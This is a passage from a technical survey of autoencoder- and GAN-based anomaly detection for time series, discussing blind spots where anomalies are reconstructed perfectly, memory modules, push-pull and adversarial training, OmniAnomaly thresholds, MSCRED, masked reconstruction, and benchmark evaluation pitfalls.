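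The proof extends to linear autoencoders, in which the encoder and decoder are matrices. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that such a network projects onto the same subspace as PCA at the global optimum of its training loss. Bias terms don't change this, because at the optimum they only subtract the training mean and add it back.

Bouman and Heskes illustrate the problem using training points that are all multiples of (1, 1). One number is enough to encode each point, and the best model replaces both coordinates with their average. It reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error, even if no training coordinate exceeded 5. The point (1, 2) is much closer to the training data, but the model reconstructs it as (1.5, 1.5), an error of about 0.71 in Euclidean distance.

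The equivalent for a time series is a model whose range consists of all weighted sums of a sine and a cosine at one frequency. It can reproduce a wave of that frequency with any height and any starting point. Suppose the clean window is such a wave, with height 1 and a whole number of cycles over 100 readings.

| Disturbance | Distance from clean window | Mean squared reconstruction error | Share of squared disturbance removed |
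|---|---|---|---|
| Height becomes 10 | 63.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Wave arrives half a cycle late | 14.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sensor dies and reads 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Ripple of height 0.2 at twice the frequency | 1.4 | 0.02 | 100% |
| One reading is off by 1 | 1 | 0.0098 | 98% |

The three largest disturbances have zero reconstruction error. If clean windows contain a little sensor noise, the dead sensor has a lower reconstruction error than they do.

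Projection removes only $\delta_{\text{out}}$, the part of a perturbation at right angles to the subspace, and keeps $\delta_{\text{in}}$, the part inside it. The reconstruction error is therefore $\|\delta_{\text{out}}\|$, which contains no information about $\|\delta_{\text{in}}\|$, the distance from the repaired window to the clean one. Flagging and repair fail together when a perturbation lies entirely inside the learned range, because the error does not reveal it and projection does not remove it. With a curved range, this happens whenever the model returns both $x$ and $x+\delta$ unchanged.

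### Experiments with nonlinear autoencoders

A nonlinear network could fail to reproduce inputs outside the region covered by the training data, but the training loss does not require this because it is computed only on inputs inside that region.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on artificial points in a plane. With ReLU units and a single cluster of points, they found an area well outside the cluster where the reconstruction error was lower than in much of the cluster. Data along a parabola gave similar areas, even with a deeper network. They attribute this to the network behaving like a linear one beyond the edge of the data, where no further ReLU units switch on or off. The error can still grow with distance if the encoder and decoder do not match exactly in that region.

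Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, largely avoided this problem. But when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid network had a band of low error between them, and a ReLU network also reconstructed points there well.

The other experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code to reproduce the digits 4, 5 and 7. They then decoded points across the whole code plane and passed the resulting images through the network again. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. When they trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. Another low-error area contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but valid.

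These blind spots depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. The researchers searched for the images deliberately, so the results show that blind spots exist but not how often real anomalies fall into them. None of the data were time series. The tenfold wave is a realistic concern for networks with an unbounded output layer. A sigmoid output layer, as in the MNIST network, cannot produce values above 1, so a network that reproduces waves scaled between 0 and 1 cannot reproduce one ten times as high.

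### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues give a more general account of these findings, in which the learned range can be too wide or too narrow. They assume that normal data come in several groups, each lying, at least locally, in its own subspace. The ideal learned range is the union of these subspaces. A wider range, the join, also contains every sum of patterns from different groups, while a narrower one, the meet, contains only what all groups share.

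For example, a building might need heating in winter and cooling in summer, but never both at once. Every window of its electricity load contains a daily pattern $b$. Winter windows add a multiple of a heating pattern $p$, and summer windows add a multiple of a cooling pattern $q$. Let $r$ be a disturbance. All four patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The table gives the distance from each window to the three possible ranges.

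| Window | Join (too wide) | Union | Meet (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, $5b+3p$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Summer, $5b+2q$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Heating and cooling together, $5b+3p+2q$ | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Winter with a disturbance, $5b+3p+2r$ | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |

An ideal model whose range is the join reproduces the impossible mixture perfectly. If its range is the meet instead, it gives a valid winter window an error of 3 and the disturbed window $5b+2r$ an error of only 2. Repair would then also delete the heating from every winter window.

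No linear model can learn this union, because the range of a linear map contains the sum of any two of its points. A linear model that reproduces both winter and summer windows must therefore also reproduce their mixtures. Yamaç and colleagues tested this on artificial data along two lines in a plane. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code had almost the same average error on normal points (0.143) and anomalies (0.136), and its AUC-ROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code length had average errors of 0.244 on normal points and 1.624 on anomalies, and its AUC-ROC was 1. With a one-number code, the linear model reconstructed both kinds of point badly, and its AUC-ROC was 0.42.

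They also derived a condition under which a code that is too short favours shared patterns. Suppose that there are $M$ equally common groups, that each averages to zero, and that the patterns specific to different groups are at right angles. A specific pattern with variance $\sigma_C^2$ within its own group then contributes only $\sigma_C^2/M$ to the variance of the pooled data. The best linear model keeps the shared patterns first if their variance $\sigma_W^2$ satisfies

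$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}$$

If a machine has ten operating modes, a pattern specific to one mode needs more than ten times the variance of a shared pattern to take precedence over it.

Much of this account concerns distances to sets and holds without assumptions about networks. Examples are the argument that linear ranges contain mixtures and the proof that a range containing all normal windows is never further from an anomaly than the union is. These distances can be treated as reconstruction errors only under ideal projection, where the network maps every input to the nearest point of its learned range. PCA does this exactly, as does a linear autoencoder at the global optimum.

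For other networks, only the conclusion about narrow ranges is guaranteed to hold. The output always lies in the learned range, so if that range is too narrow, a valid window outside it has an error at least as large as its distance from the range. If the range is too wide, mixtures inside it are guaranteed to have zero error only under ideal projection. In the MNIST experiment, every image decoded from the code plane was in the learned range by definition, yet many had large errors when they passed through the network again.

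### Shorter codes

Shortening the latent code to narrow the range does not prevent extrapolation. Bouman and Heskes acknowledge that a short enough code stops the network from simply copying its input, but the model that returns (100, 100) unchanged has a one-number code, the shortest possible, and the MNIST network had a two-number code for an image of 784 pixels.

A shorter code can also make detection worse. When Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the MNIST network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of nine numbers instead of two, F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.78 and AUC-ROC from 0.87 to 0.89. They also tested a large pretrained image autoencoder that loses fine detail. It reconstructed blurred photographs more accurately than sharp ones, so its average AUC-ROC for detecting blur was only 0.13. Similarly, a time-series model that reproduces only slow movements could reconstruct a series more accurately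 after a sensor fault has smoothed it.

### Memory modules

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, restrict the codes that can reach the decoder. Their autoencoder stores $N$ codes $m_1,\dots,m_N$, which it learns from normal data. It compares the code $z$ of an input with each stored code and passes on a weighted average:

$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,m_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(z,m_j))}$$

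Here $\cos(z,m_i)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so $\hat{z}$ lies between the stored codes however extreme the input, which rules out unlimited extrapolation. If the stored codes in the diagonal example stand for points from (1, 1) to (5, 5), the output cannot go beyond (5, 5), and the error for (100, 100) is at least 134.

Mixtures are harder to exclude, because an average of a winter code and a summer code may decode to a window with both heating and cooling. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most about 7.4 times the smallest, and every stored code contributes to the average. Gong and colleagues note that combining so many codes can still rebuild anomalies. So they set to zero all weights below a threshold, typically between $1/N$ and $3/N$, rescale the rest, and add a training penalty that favours a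 few large weights.

In their tests, the memory raised AUC-ROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, from 0.571 to 0.609 on small colour photographs and from 0.917 to 0.941 on a surveillance video collection. On MNIST, the memory produced most of the gain even without the measures against dense weights. Bouman and Heskes object that a memory severely reduces how well the model can reconstruct. That would matter most for repair, which needs the details of normal windows as well as their general shape.

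The versions for time series give up the strict limit on codes. In *MEMTO* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the decoder receives both the retrieved average and the original code. It can therefore learn to rely mostly on the original code, and then the memory does not bound the learned range. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines the two codes in the same way, adding a memory to a network pretrained on series from many fields. Yoon and colleagues argue that such broad training makes a model more likely to reconstruct unfamiliar anomalies. Their model had higher AUC scores than the comparison methods on 23 single-channel datasets, but a better average score does not show that the blind spots are gone.

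Song and colleagues also use the distance between a time step's code $q_t$ and the nearest stored code $m_t^{\ast}$. Their anomaly score is

$$A_t = \frac{\exp(\|q_t-m_t^{\ast}\|^2)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\|q_k-m_k^{\ast}\|^2)}\;\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2$$

where $k$ runs over the time steps of the window. Because the two factors multiply, a perfectly reconstructed anomaly scores zero however unusual its code is. Their average F1 of 95.7 per cent on five multi-channel collections relies on point adjustment, so it is weak evidence that the memory solves the problem.

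A separate alarm based on the code alone would catch the tenfold wave, whose code is ten times too long. It could still miss the blend of 0 and 1, whose code lay where the normal groups meet. It also would not improve the repair, because it does not change the reconstruction.

### Adversarially robust training

*ARAE*, by Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), changes the training data instead of the architecture. For each clean image $x$, projected gradient descent finds the perturbation that moves the latent code furthest while changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$:

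$$\delta^{\ast} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{enc}(x)\|^2$$

The autoencoder then learns to recover the clean image from the perturbed one and to keep the two codes close together:

$$L = \|x-\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta^{\ast}))\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta^{\ast})-\mathrm{enc}(x)\|^2$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$. Without the second term, this would be a denoising autoencoder trained on deliberately difficult perturbations in place of random noise. Salehi and colleagues expect a stable code to depend on features specific to the normal class, and not on general ones, such as short strokes, from which a decoder could assemble almost any digit.

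The model's average AUC-ROC was 97.5 per cent with one digit as the normal class and the other nine as anomalies, compared with 95.9 per cent for an ordinary denoising autoencoder with the same layers. Perturbations chosen to increase the reconstruction error instead of moving the code gave 96.4 per cent. For the digit 8, the model also lost less accuracy under attack than another detector did, but the attacks altered only normal images to cause false alarms and did not try to hide anomalies.

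Salehi and colleagues tested only images. Their training constrains the network only within $\epsilon$ of normal data, and the tenfold wave is far outside that region. Bouman and Heskes also doubt that such training makes an autoencoder reliable, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data.

### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues address the excess range directly. Their method perturbs a clean window $x$ to give $\tilde{x} = x+\delta$, reconstructs it as $\hat{x} = R(\tilde{x})$ and applies the loss

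$$L_{PP} = \|\hat{x}-x\| + \max\{0,\;\alpha\|\delta\|-\|\hat{x}-\tilde{x}\|\}$$

The "pull" term is the loss of a denoising autoencoder, up to squaring. The "push" term penalises outputs that lie closer to the perturbed input than $\alpha$ times the size of the perturbation. Training also includes the ordinary reconstruction loss on clean windows and an optional penalty that favours sparse codes.

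Suppose the perturbation has size 2. At $\alpha = 1$, a model that copies its input has a loss of 2 + 2 = 4, while a perfect repair has a loss of zero. Yamaç and colleagues mostly obtained their best results with $\alpha$ at 2 or 3, but at these values an output that overshoots the clean window, in the direction away from the perturbed input, can have the same loss as a perfect repair. At $\alpha = 2$, for example, the loss is 0 + 2 = 2 for a perfect repair, 1 + 1 = 2 for an overshoot of 1, and 2 + 0 = 2 for an overshoot of 2. Overshooting makes the perturbation easier to flag, but it leaves the repaired window wrong.

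An extended form of the method, nested manifold carving, freezes the trained autoencoder and trains a second one on its latent codes. The following table shows results for two data sets, MNIST and Arrhythmia. In the MNIST test, the digits 4, 5 and 7 were treated as normal. Arrhythmia contains 452 patient records, each with 274 numerical features rather than a raw heartbeat series.

| Training | MNIST, F1 | Arrhythmia, F1 |
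|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.780 | 0.608 |
| Pull term only | 0.783 | 0.631 |
| Push and pull | 0.792 | 0.677 |
| Push and pull, nested | 0.798 | 0.708 |

The gains on MNIST are small. Those on Arrhythmia are larger, but F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.06 across training runs for both push-pull versions. For Arrhythmia, the researchers also chose which training checkpoint to keep using a validation set with labelled anomalies, which an operator facing unknown faults would not have.

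Yamaç and colleagues also report results on electrocardiograms (ECGs), but these do not test the push-pull loss or anomaly detection, and they give no information about the reconstruction error of abnormal heartbeats. They pretrained two nested networks on about 165,000 unlabelled recordings by hiding parts of the data and reconstructing them. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier to recognise diagnoses and other ECG features. The second network raised AUC-ROC on all five classification tasks, for instance from 0.892 to 0.928 on diagnostic subclasses, which suggests that nesting produces useful codes for ECGs.

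The loss does provide a guarantee, even without an ideal projection. If the push term is at most $\varepsilon$ for a perturbed window, its reconstruction error, measured as a distance, is at least $\alpha\|\delta\|-\varepsilon$. But the guarantee covers only perturbations sampled during training, and choosing them requires some knowledge of what counts as abnormal. If normal waves have heights from 1 to 5, doubling a wave of height 2 produces another normal wave, and the push term then conflicts with the reconstruction loss on clean windows. Multiplying every wave by ten avoids this conflict, but engineers would have to anticipate that fault. White noise is a poor substitute, because on average only 2 per cent of its energy lies in the two-dimensional range that contains the tenfold wave.

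## Detection experiments with autoencoders

Push-pull training is a late variant of an older idea, which is to train a network to return the undamaged version of a damaged input. The first experiments with this idea were mostly unrelated to faults in time series. Most detection research instead trained ordinary autoencoders on clean windows. Later designs changed what the network reconstructs or how its error becomes a score.

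### The denoising autoencoder

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained denoising autoencoders on images in which they had set randomly chosen pixels to zero. They credit LeCun and Gallinari with using autoencoders to remove noise in 1987, but their own aim was to learn codes that would help a classifier.

Vincent and colleagues trained three denoising autoencoders in sequence, each on the codes produced by the one before, and then trained the whole stack to classify images. Its test error was lower than that of a stack of ordinary autoencoders on seven of eight tasks. On handwritten digits with photographic backgrounds, the error fell from 23.0 to 16.7 per cent. They did not measure how well the network restored a damaged image.

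Copying a damaged input does not minimise the loss, so the code need not be shorter than the input. Most of the best models had a first layer of about 2,000 units for images of 784 pixels. However, a network trained only to fill in zeros is unlikely to correct an implausible reading of 11.

Denoising autoencoders remain relatively rare in anomaly detection for time series, according to Cao and colleagues.

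### The LSTM encoder-decoder

*LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (Malhotra, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) deals with machines such as earth diggers, whose loads and manual controls can change without warning. Forecasting the next reading often fails on such data. Reconstruction is easier because the model receives the whole window before reproducing any of it.

The encoder and decoder are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a series one step at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The encoder reads the window in order, and its final hidden state is the latent code. The decoder starts from this code and produces the readings in reverse order, from last to first. At each step, a linear layer converts the hidden state into a reading, which the decoder uses as input for the next step.

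During training, the decoder receives the true reading at each step. During detection, it receives its own output instead, so an anomalous reading can influence the reconstruction only through the code.

The next stage turns errors into scores. Let $r_t = |x_t-\hat{x}_t|$ be the vector of absolute errors at time $t$, with one entry per channel. Malhotra and colleagues computed these errors on normal windows that they had not used to fit the weights, although they did use them to decide when to stop training. They then fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scored each new time step by

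$$a_t = (r_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r_t-\mu)$$

The covariance matrix accounts for channels whose errors usually rise together. Suppose two channels have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both errors are 2 above their means, the score is about 4. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the score is 80, because that combination is much rarer in normal data. The formula also gives high scores to unusually small errors. In a single channel with a mean error of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, errors of 0.7 and 0.1 both score 9.

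For four of the five data sets, Malhotra and colleagues chose the threshold and the code length using validation data with labelled anomalies. They maximised a weighted version of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05 or 0.1, this measure depends far more on precision than on recall. They justified this by noting that the labels mark a whole window as anomalous even if only a few of its readings are. The ECG recording contained only one anomaly, so for that recording they set the threshold at the mean score on normal data plus one standard deviation.

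The last column of the table gives the ordinary F1 that follows from the published precision and recall.

| Data | Window length | Code length | Precision | Recall | $F_\beta$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand | 84 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Space shuttle valve | 500 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Engine, predictable | 30 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Engine, unpredictable | 30 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
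| ECG | 208 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Almost every flagged reading lay in an anomalous window, but the detector flagged very few of the readings in those windows. The low recall is partly due to the labels. In the power data, an anomalous window was a week with unusually low demand on at least one weekday, and the other days could be normal. The engine labels were guesses based on a repair date, with the last few runs before it counted as anomalous and the first few after it as normal.

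None of these tests used several channels at once, despite the paper's title. Malhotra and colleagues reduced the readings from the engines' 12 sensors to their first principal component, which captured 72 per cent of the variance for one engine and 61 per cent for the other. The codes for the engine data were also longer than the windows, so their length alone did not prevent the autoencoder from copying its input.

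An earlier LSTM forecaster by the same group did better than the encoder-decoder on the three predictable data sets used in both studies. Its $F_{0.1}$ was 0.90 on power demand, 0.84 on the shuttle and 0.89 on the predictable engine. The encoder-decoder's published scores for the shuttle and engine use $\beta = 0.05$. Recalculating them with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers them to roughly 0.76 and 0.65, which widens the gap.

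The forecaster failed on the unpredictable engine, with a precision of 0.03 and a recall of 0.07. The paper gives two results for the encoder-decoder on this engine, the one in the table and another with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.18. Either result supports the original argument that reconstruction can work where forecasting does not, at least for one engine.

### Variational autoencoders and OmniAnomaly

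A squared error treats a deviation of 2 in the same way in a steady channel and in an erratic one. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can distinguish the two because its decoder outputs a probability distribution for each reading. Its encoder likewise outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z\mid x)$, instead of a single code. Li, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection of Time Series With Smoothness-Inducing Sequential Variational Auto-Encoder*, give the quantity that training maximises:

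$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards codes from which the decoder assigns a high probability to the original window. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes moves away from a fixed reference distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard normal.

The same log probability can serve as the anomaly score, known as the reconstruction probability. If the decoder predicts a reading with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

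$$-\log p(x\mid z) = \frac{(x-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma + \text{constant}$$

An error of 2 raises this score by 8 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but by only 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 4. Li and colleagues warn that this flexibility can make the model fragile when the data contain anomalies, and they add a penalty on reconstructions that are not smooth over time.

*Robust anomaly detection for multivariate time series through stochastic recurrent neural network* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OmniAnomaly, a VAE with recurrent networks in both the encoder and the decoder. The code for each time step depends on the code for the previous one. A normalizing flow, which is a series of invertible transformations, lets the codes follow a non-normal distribution. The score is the log probability of a time step given the codes, so low values indicate anomalies.

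To set the threshold, OmniAnomaly uses a technique from the statistics of extreme events called peaks over threshold. Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, explain the procedure. It starts with a low cut-off $u$ that a small share $k$ of the training scores fall below, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution, with scale $b$ and shape $\gamma$, to the distances by which they do so. The final threshold is

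$$\tau = u - \frac{b}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{q}{k}\right)^{-\gamma}-1\right]$$

where $q$ is the intended share of false alarms on normal data. With $k = 0.005$, $q = 0.0001$, $b = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, the threshold lies about 59 below $u$. A training series of 24,000 readings would then provide 120 scores for the fit, of which only two or three should lie beyond the final threshold. This avoids assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, but it extrapolates from few data.

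Su and colleagues tested the model on two NASA collections, from a satellite and a Mars rover, and on a new one, the Server Machine Dataset. The new collection covers 28 servers at an internet company, with 38 measurements per minute for about five weeks. The first half of each recording is for training and the second half for testing. According to the *OmniAnomaly* page on GitHub, 4.16 per cent of the test readings are anomalous for the servers, 13.13 per cent for the satellite and 10.72 per cent for the rover.

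OmniAnomaly had an average F1 of 0.86 over the three collections, 0.09 above the best competing method. On the server data, using peaks over threshold and point adjustment, it had a precision of 0.833, a recall of 0.945 and an F1 of 0.886. The best baseline was an earlier VAE built from LSTMs. Its published F1 was 0.784, although its published precision and recall would give 0.748.

Alves and colleagues ran the original code 100 times on each server with the same settings and scoring rule. The average F1 was 0.746. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall across servers, which they consider closest to the original calculation, gave 0.811. Picking the best run for each server raised this to about 0.90, so the published 0.886 is near the top of what the code produced. Scores ranged from very low to nearly perfect across servers, with a standard deviation of 0.283.

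Much of the loss came from the threshold. When Alves and colleagues instead used the test labels to choose the best threshold for each server, the average F1 rose to 0.933. The scores therefore separated the labelled faults well under this lenient rule, but the automatic threshold often did not achieve that separation.

### Correlations between channels

A fault can leave every channel looking normal and change only how the channels relate to each other. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Neural Network for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis*, designed the Multi-Scale Convolutional Recurrent Encoder-Decoder (MSCRED) for this case. It does not reconstruct readings. For each pair of channels $i$ and $j$, it first computes the average product over the last $w$ steps,

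$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{s=0}^{w} x_{i,t-s}\,x_{j,t-s}$$

and arranges these values in a square table, the signature matrix. It does this for $w$ = 10, 30 and 60, which gives three matrices at a time.

Suppose two channels carry the same sine wave with amplitude 1. Over a whole number of cycles, their average product is 0.5. If one wave arrives half a cycle late, the average becomes −0.5, even though each channel is still a perfect sine wave. In the earlier single-channel example, the same delay produced no reconstruction error.

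A convolutional encoder compresses the matrices. Recurrent layers then combine the results over five successive time points, giving more weight to those that resemble the current one, and a decoder rebuilds the matrices. The anomaly score is the number of entries in the $w = 10$ matrix whose error exceeds a set limit. Each row belongs to one channel, so the rows with the most such entries also indicate which sensors may have caused the problem.

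The main test used 23,040 time steps of data from 36 sensors in a power plant. The operator had identified one anomaly, and Zhang and colleagues injected four more. Over five runs, MSCRED had an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the best baseline, an LSTM forecaster. On artificial sine waves with five injected anomalies, the scores were 0.89 and 0.72. With only five anomalies in each test, detecting one more or one fewer changes a run's recall by 20 percentage points.

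A second power plant, with 920 sensors and 11 labelled anomalies, provides better evidence. MSCRED found seven of the anomalies and raised six false alarms, while the forecaster found five and raised 12. The size of the signature matrix is a practical limit because it grows with the square of the number of sensors, from 1,296 entries for 36 sensors to 846,400 for 920.

The threshold rule in the main test is hard to interpret. It multiplies the highest score in a validation period by a factor between 1 and 2, chosen to maximise F1 over the same period. But no validation score can exceed a threshold set this way, so validation F1 can't be used to choose between factors. The paper doesn't make clear how Zhang and colleagues chose the factor.

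MSCRED also cannot repair a series, because even a perfect reconstruction of the matrix would not determine the window it came from. The matrix stays the same if every reading changes sign, or if the readings within the window are reordered in the same way in all channels.

### Masked reconstruction

In an ordinary autoencoder, an anomalous reading helps to determine its own reconstruction. Masked autoencoders try to prevent this by hiding part of the window and reconstructing it from the rest. If $M_t$ is 1 for hidden readings and 0 for visible ones, the training loss is

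$$L = \frac{\sum_t M_t\,(x_t-\hat{x}_t)^2}{\sum_t M_t}$$

In the six-point window from earlier, the third reading arrived as 11 instead of 6. The minimal autoencoder reconstructed it as 8, a squared error of 9 against the received value. If the model instead fits the height to the other five readings, it recovers the true height of 3 and reconstructs the third reading as exactly 6. The squared error at that reading rises to 25, so the perturbation is easier to flag and the repair is more accurate.

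Hiding the wrong reading has the opposite effect. If the mask covers the fourth reading, the faulty 11 remains visible and raises the estimated height to 4.67, so the model predicts 9.33 for the hidden reading, whose correct value is 6. Masking also does not help with the calibration fault that scales the whole window, because the visible readings are scaled too and lead the model to predict the scaled value of the hidden one.

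The choice of mask is therefore central. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) notes that random masks can hide too much of the normal context, while regularly spaced masks can leave enough of an anomaly visible for the model to reconstruct it. An earlier method, TFMAE, hides the stretches with the highest variance, so it can leave the readings of a sensor stuck at one value visible. *VAN-AD* (2026) converts the series to images and reconstructs them with a masked autoencoder pretrained on photographs. It uses two complementary checkerboard masks, so that each part of the window is hidden once.

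Some methods use masks only in training. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Hiding 30 per cent of the picture in small patches gave the best AUC. At test time the network receives the complete spectrogram, so an anomaly can still influence its own reconstruction.

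*LEAP* (2026) does masked prediction with a transformer, a network that directly relates all parts of the window to one another instead of reading them in order. It combines the prediction error with other evidence, including how unusual the latent code is, so a good detection score does not necessarily mean good reconstruction.

### Small models and computing cost

Wani and Sarangi built their autoencoder for devices with little memory. A wavelet transform first splits each window of 64 readings into differences between neighbours and a smoothed series half as long, then splits the smoothed series twice more. This gives three sets of detail, with 32, 16 and 8 values, and a slow component with 8. Each has its own small autoencoder. The score is a weighted sum of the errors:

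$$S = \omega_0\|x-\hat{x}\| + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\omega_k\|h_k-\hat{h}_k\| + \omega_4\|l-\hat{l}\|$$

where $h_k$ are the sets of detail and $l$ is the slow component. A small fault that affects only one time scale can then stand out in its own term.

The table compares this model with two larger VAE-based models on Yahoo web traffic data and two series from the Numenta benchmark.

| Model | Yahoo A1, F1 | Yahoo A2, F1 | New York taxis, F1 | Machine temperature, F1 | Parameters | Size |
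|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet autoencoder | 0.942 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.600 | 97,000 | 425 KB |
| VAE-LSTM | 0.919 | 0.644 | 0.570 | 0.748 | 700,000 | 2.8 MB |
| FCVAE | 0.791 | 0.895 | 0.860 | 0.200 | 1,400,000 | 13 MB |

Wani and Sarangi report that latency fell ninefold and power consumption halved on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks on site. FCVAE was the slowest model and had the highest power peaks.

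The figures for computing resources are more reliable than the accuracy figures. Wani and Sarangi used point adjustment and chose the threshold with the highest F1, which requires labels. They also trained a separate model for each series and tuned its weights, whereas FCVAE used one model for all the series in a benchmark.

The best result in the table is for Yahoo A2, where Wani and Sarangi set $\omega_0$ and $\omega_4$ to zero so that trends would not obscure short anomalies. They use the same weighted sum as the training loss, so the autoencoder is not trained to reproduce the slow component. The model can detect almost every labelled anomaly, but its reconstruction of the whole series is useless as a repair.

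Newer evaluations often use TSB-AD, a large collection of labelled series. *FourStat* (2026), which presents a detector made of two autoencoders, uses only series with clean and sufficiently long training data, representative normal behaviour and exactly one anomaly in the test part. This makes each success or failure easy to interpret, but an operator's archive may meet none of these conditions. The selected series also do not test resistance to adaptive attacks.

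Training takes up most of the running time when each series needs its own model. For *LEAP*, producing the scores took 10 per cent of the average running time on multi-channel series and 18 per cent on single-channel ones. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) timed several deep detectors on TSB-AD at 2.5 to 7 seconds per multi-channel series on a GPU, including training. Short programs written by a language model were 10 to 100 times faster on one CPU core, and they detected anomalies in the multi-channel series more accurately than any other method in the comparison.

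## Detection experiments with adversarially trained reconstruction models

A plain GAN has no encoder to find the code for a given window, so researchers have either searched for each window's code or built an encoder into the GAN. Few of their experiments isolate the effect of adversarial training, but several allow a rough comparison with an ordinary autoencoder.

### Searching for latent codes

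Bashar and Nayak (2020), in *TAnoGAN*, describe the search step by step. It starts from a random code $z$, and the generator produces the window $G(z)$. A loss then measures how far this window is from the received one:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = (1-\gamma)\sum|x-G(z)| + \gamma\sum|f(x)-f(G(z))|$$

Here $f$ is the output of an intermediate layer of the discriminator, so the $\gamma$ term compares the features the discriminator uses to separate real from artificial windows. The other term compares the readings themselves. Gradient descent changes $z$ to lower the loss, with the weights of both networks fixed. After a set number of steps, $G(z)$ is the reconstruction and the remaining loss is the anomaly score.

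The decoder from the six-point example can serve as a generator, $G(z) = z\cdot(0,1,2,2,1,0)$. Suppose the search minimises the sum of squared errors for the received window (0, 3, 11, 6, 3, 0) with a step size of 0.02. Starting from $z = 1$, it moves to 2.2, 2.92 and 3.35 and approaches 4, which the encoder computes in one step. Stopping early also makes reconstructions of clean windows less accurate. For an undisturbed window of height 3, three steps from the same start reach only 2.57 and leave a mean squared error of 0.31, although the generator could reproduce the window exactly.

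With a real generator, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, as Heckel and colleagues found, so a window's score can depend on the random starting code.

The search also takes a lot of computation. One of the test recordings below has 449,919 readings, which gives about 45,000 windows if a new one starts at every tenth reading. At 100 steps per window, for example, the generator runs about 4.5 million times, with a gradient computation each time. An encoder needs one pass per window. *TadGAN* (Geiger, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Zenati and colleagues that the search is impractical for large data sets and real-time use.

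### MAD-GAN

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *MAD-GAN*, applied the search to industrial data with many channels, using LSTMs for both the generator and the discriminator. The search looks for the code whose output is most similar to the received window, and they suggest covariance as a simple measure of similarity. Covariance is a doubtful choice because adding a constant to the generated window leaves it unchanged, so the search can settle on the right shape at the wrong level. An enlarged copy of the received window also has a higher covariance with it than an exact copy does.

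The anomaly score at each time step combines the reconstruction error with the discriminator's output:

$$L_t = \lambda\sum_{c}|x_{t,c}-\hat{x}_{t,c}| + (1-\lambda)\,D(x)$$

A reading's final score is the average of its scores over all the windows that contain it. As printed, the two terms move in opposite directions, because training pushes $D$ towards 1 for real windows, whereas the reconstruction error should be high for anomalies. An implementation has to reverse the discriminator's output, for instance to $1-D(x)$, so that both terms rise for anomalies.

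The main test data came from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant for security research, with 51 sensor and actuator signals. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the experimenters carried out 36 attacks over the next four. In one, the attacker changed a tank's reported water level from 800 to 200 millimetres. The controller then stopped a pump, and the plant produced less treated water. WADI, a related water distribution system, provided 103 signals, recorded over 14 days of normal operation and two further days with 15 attacks.

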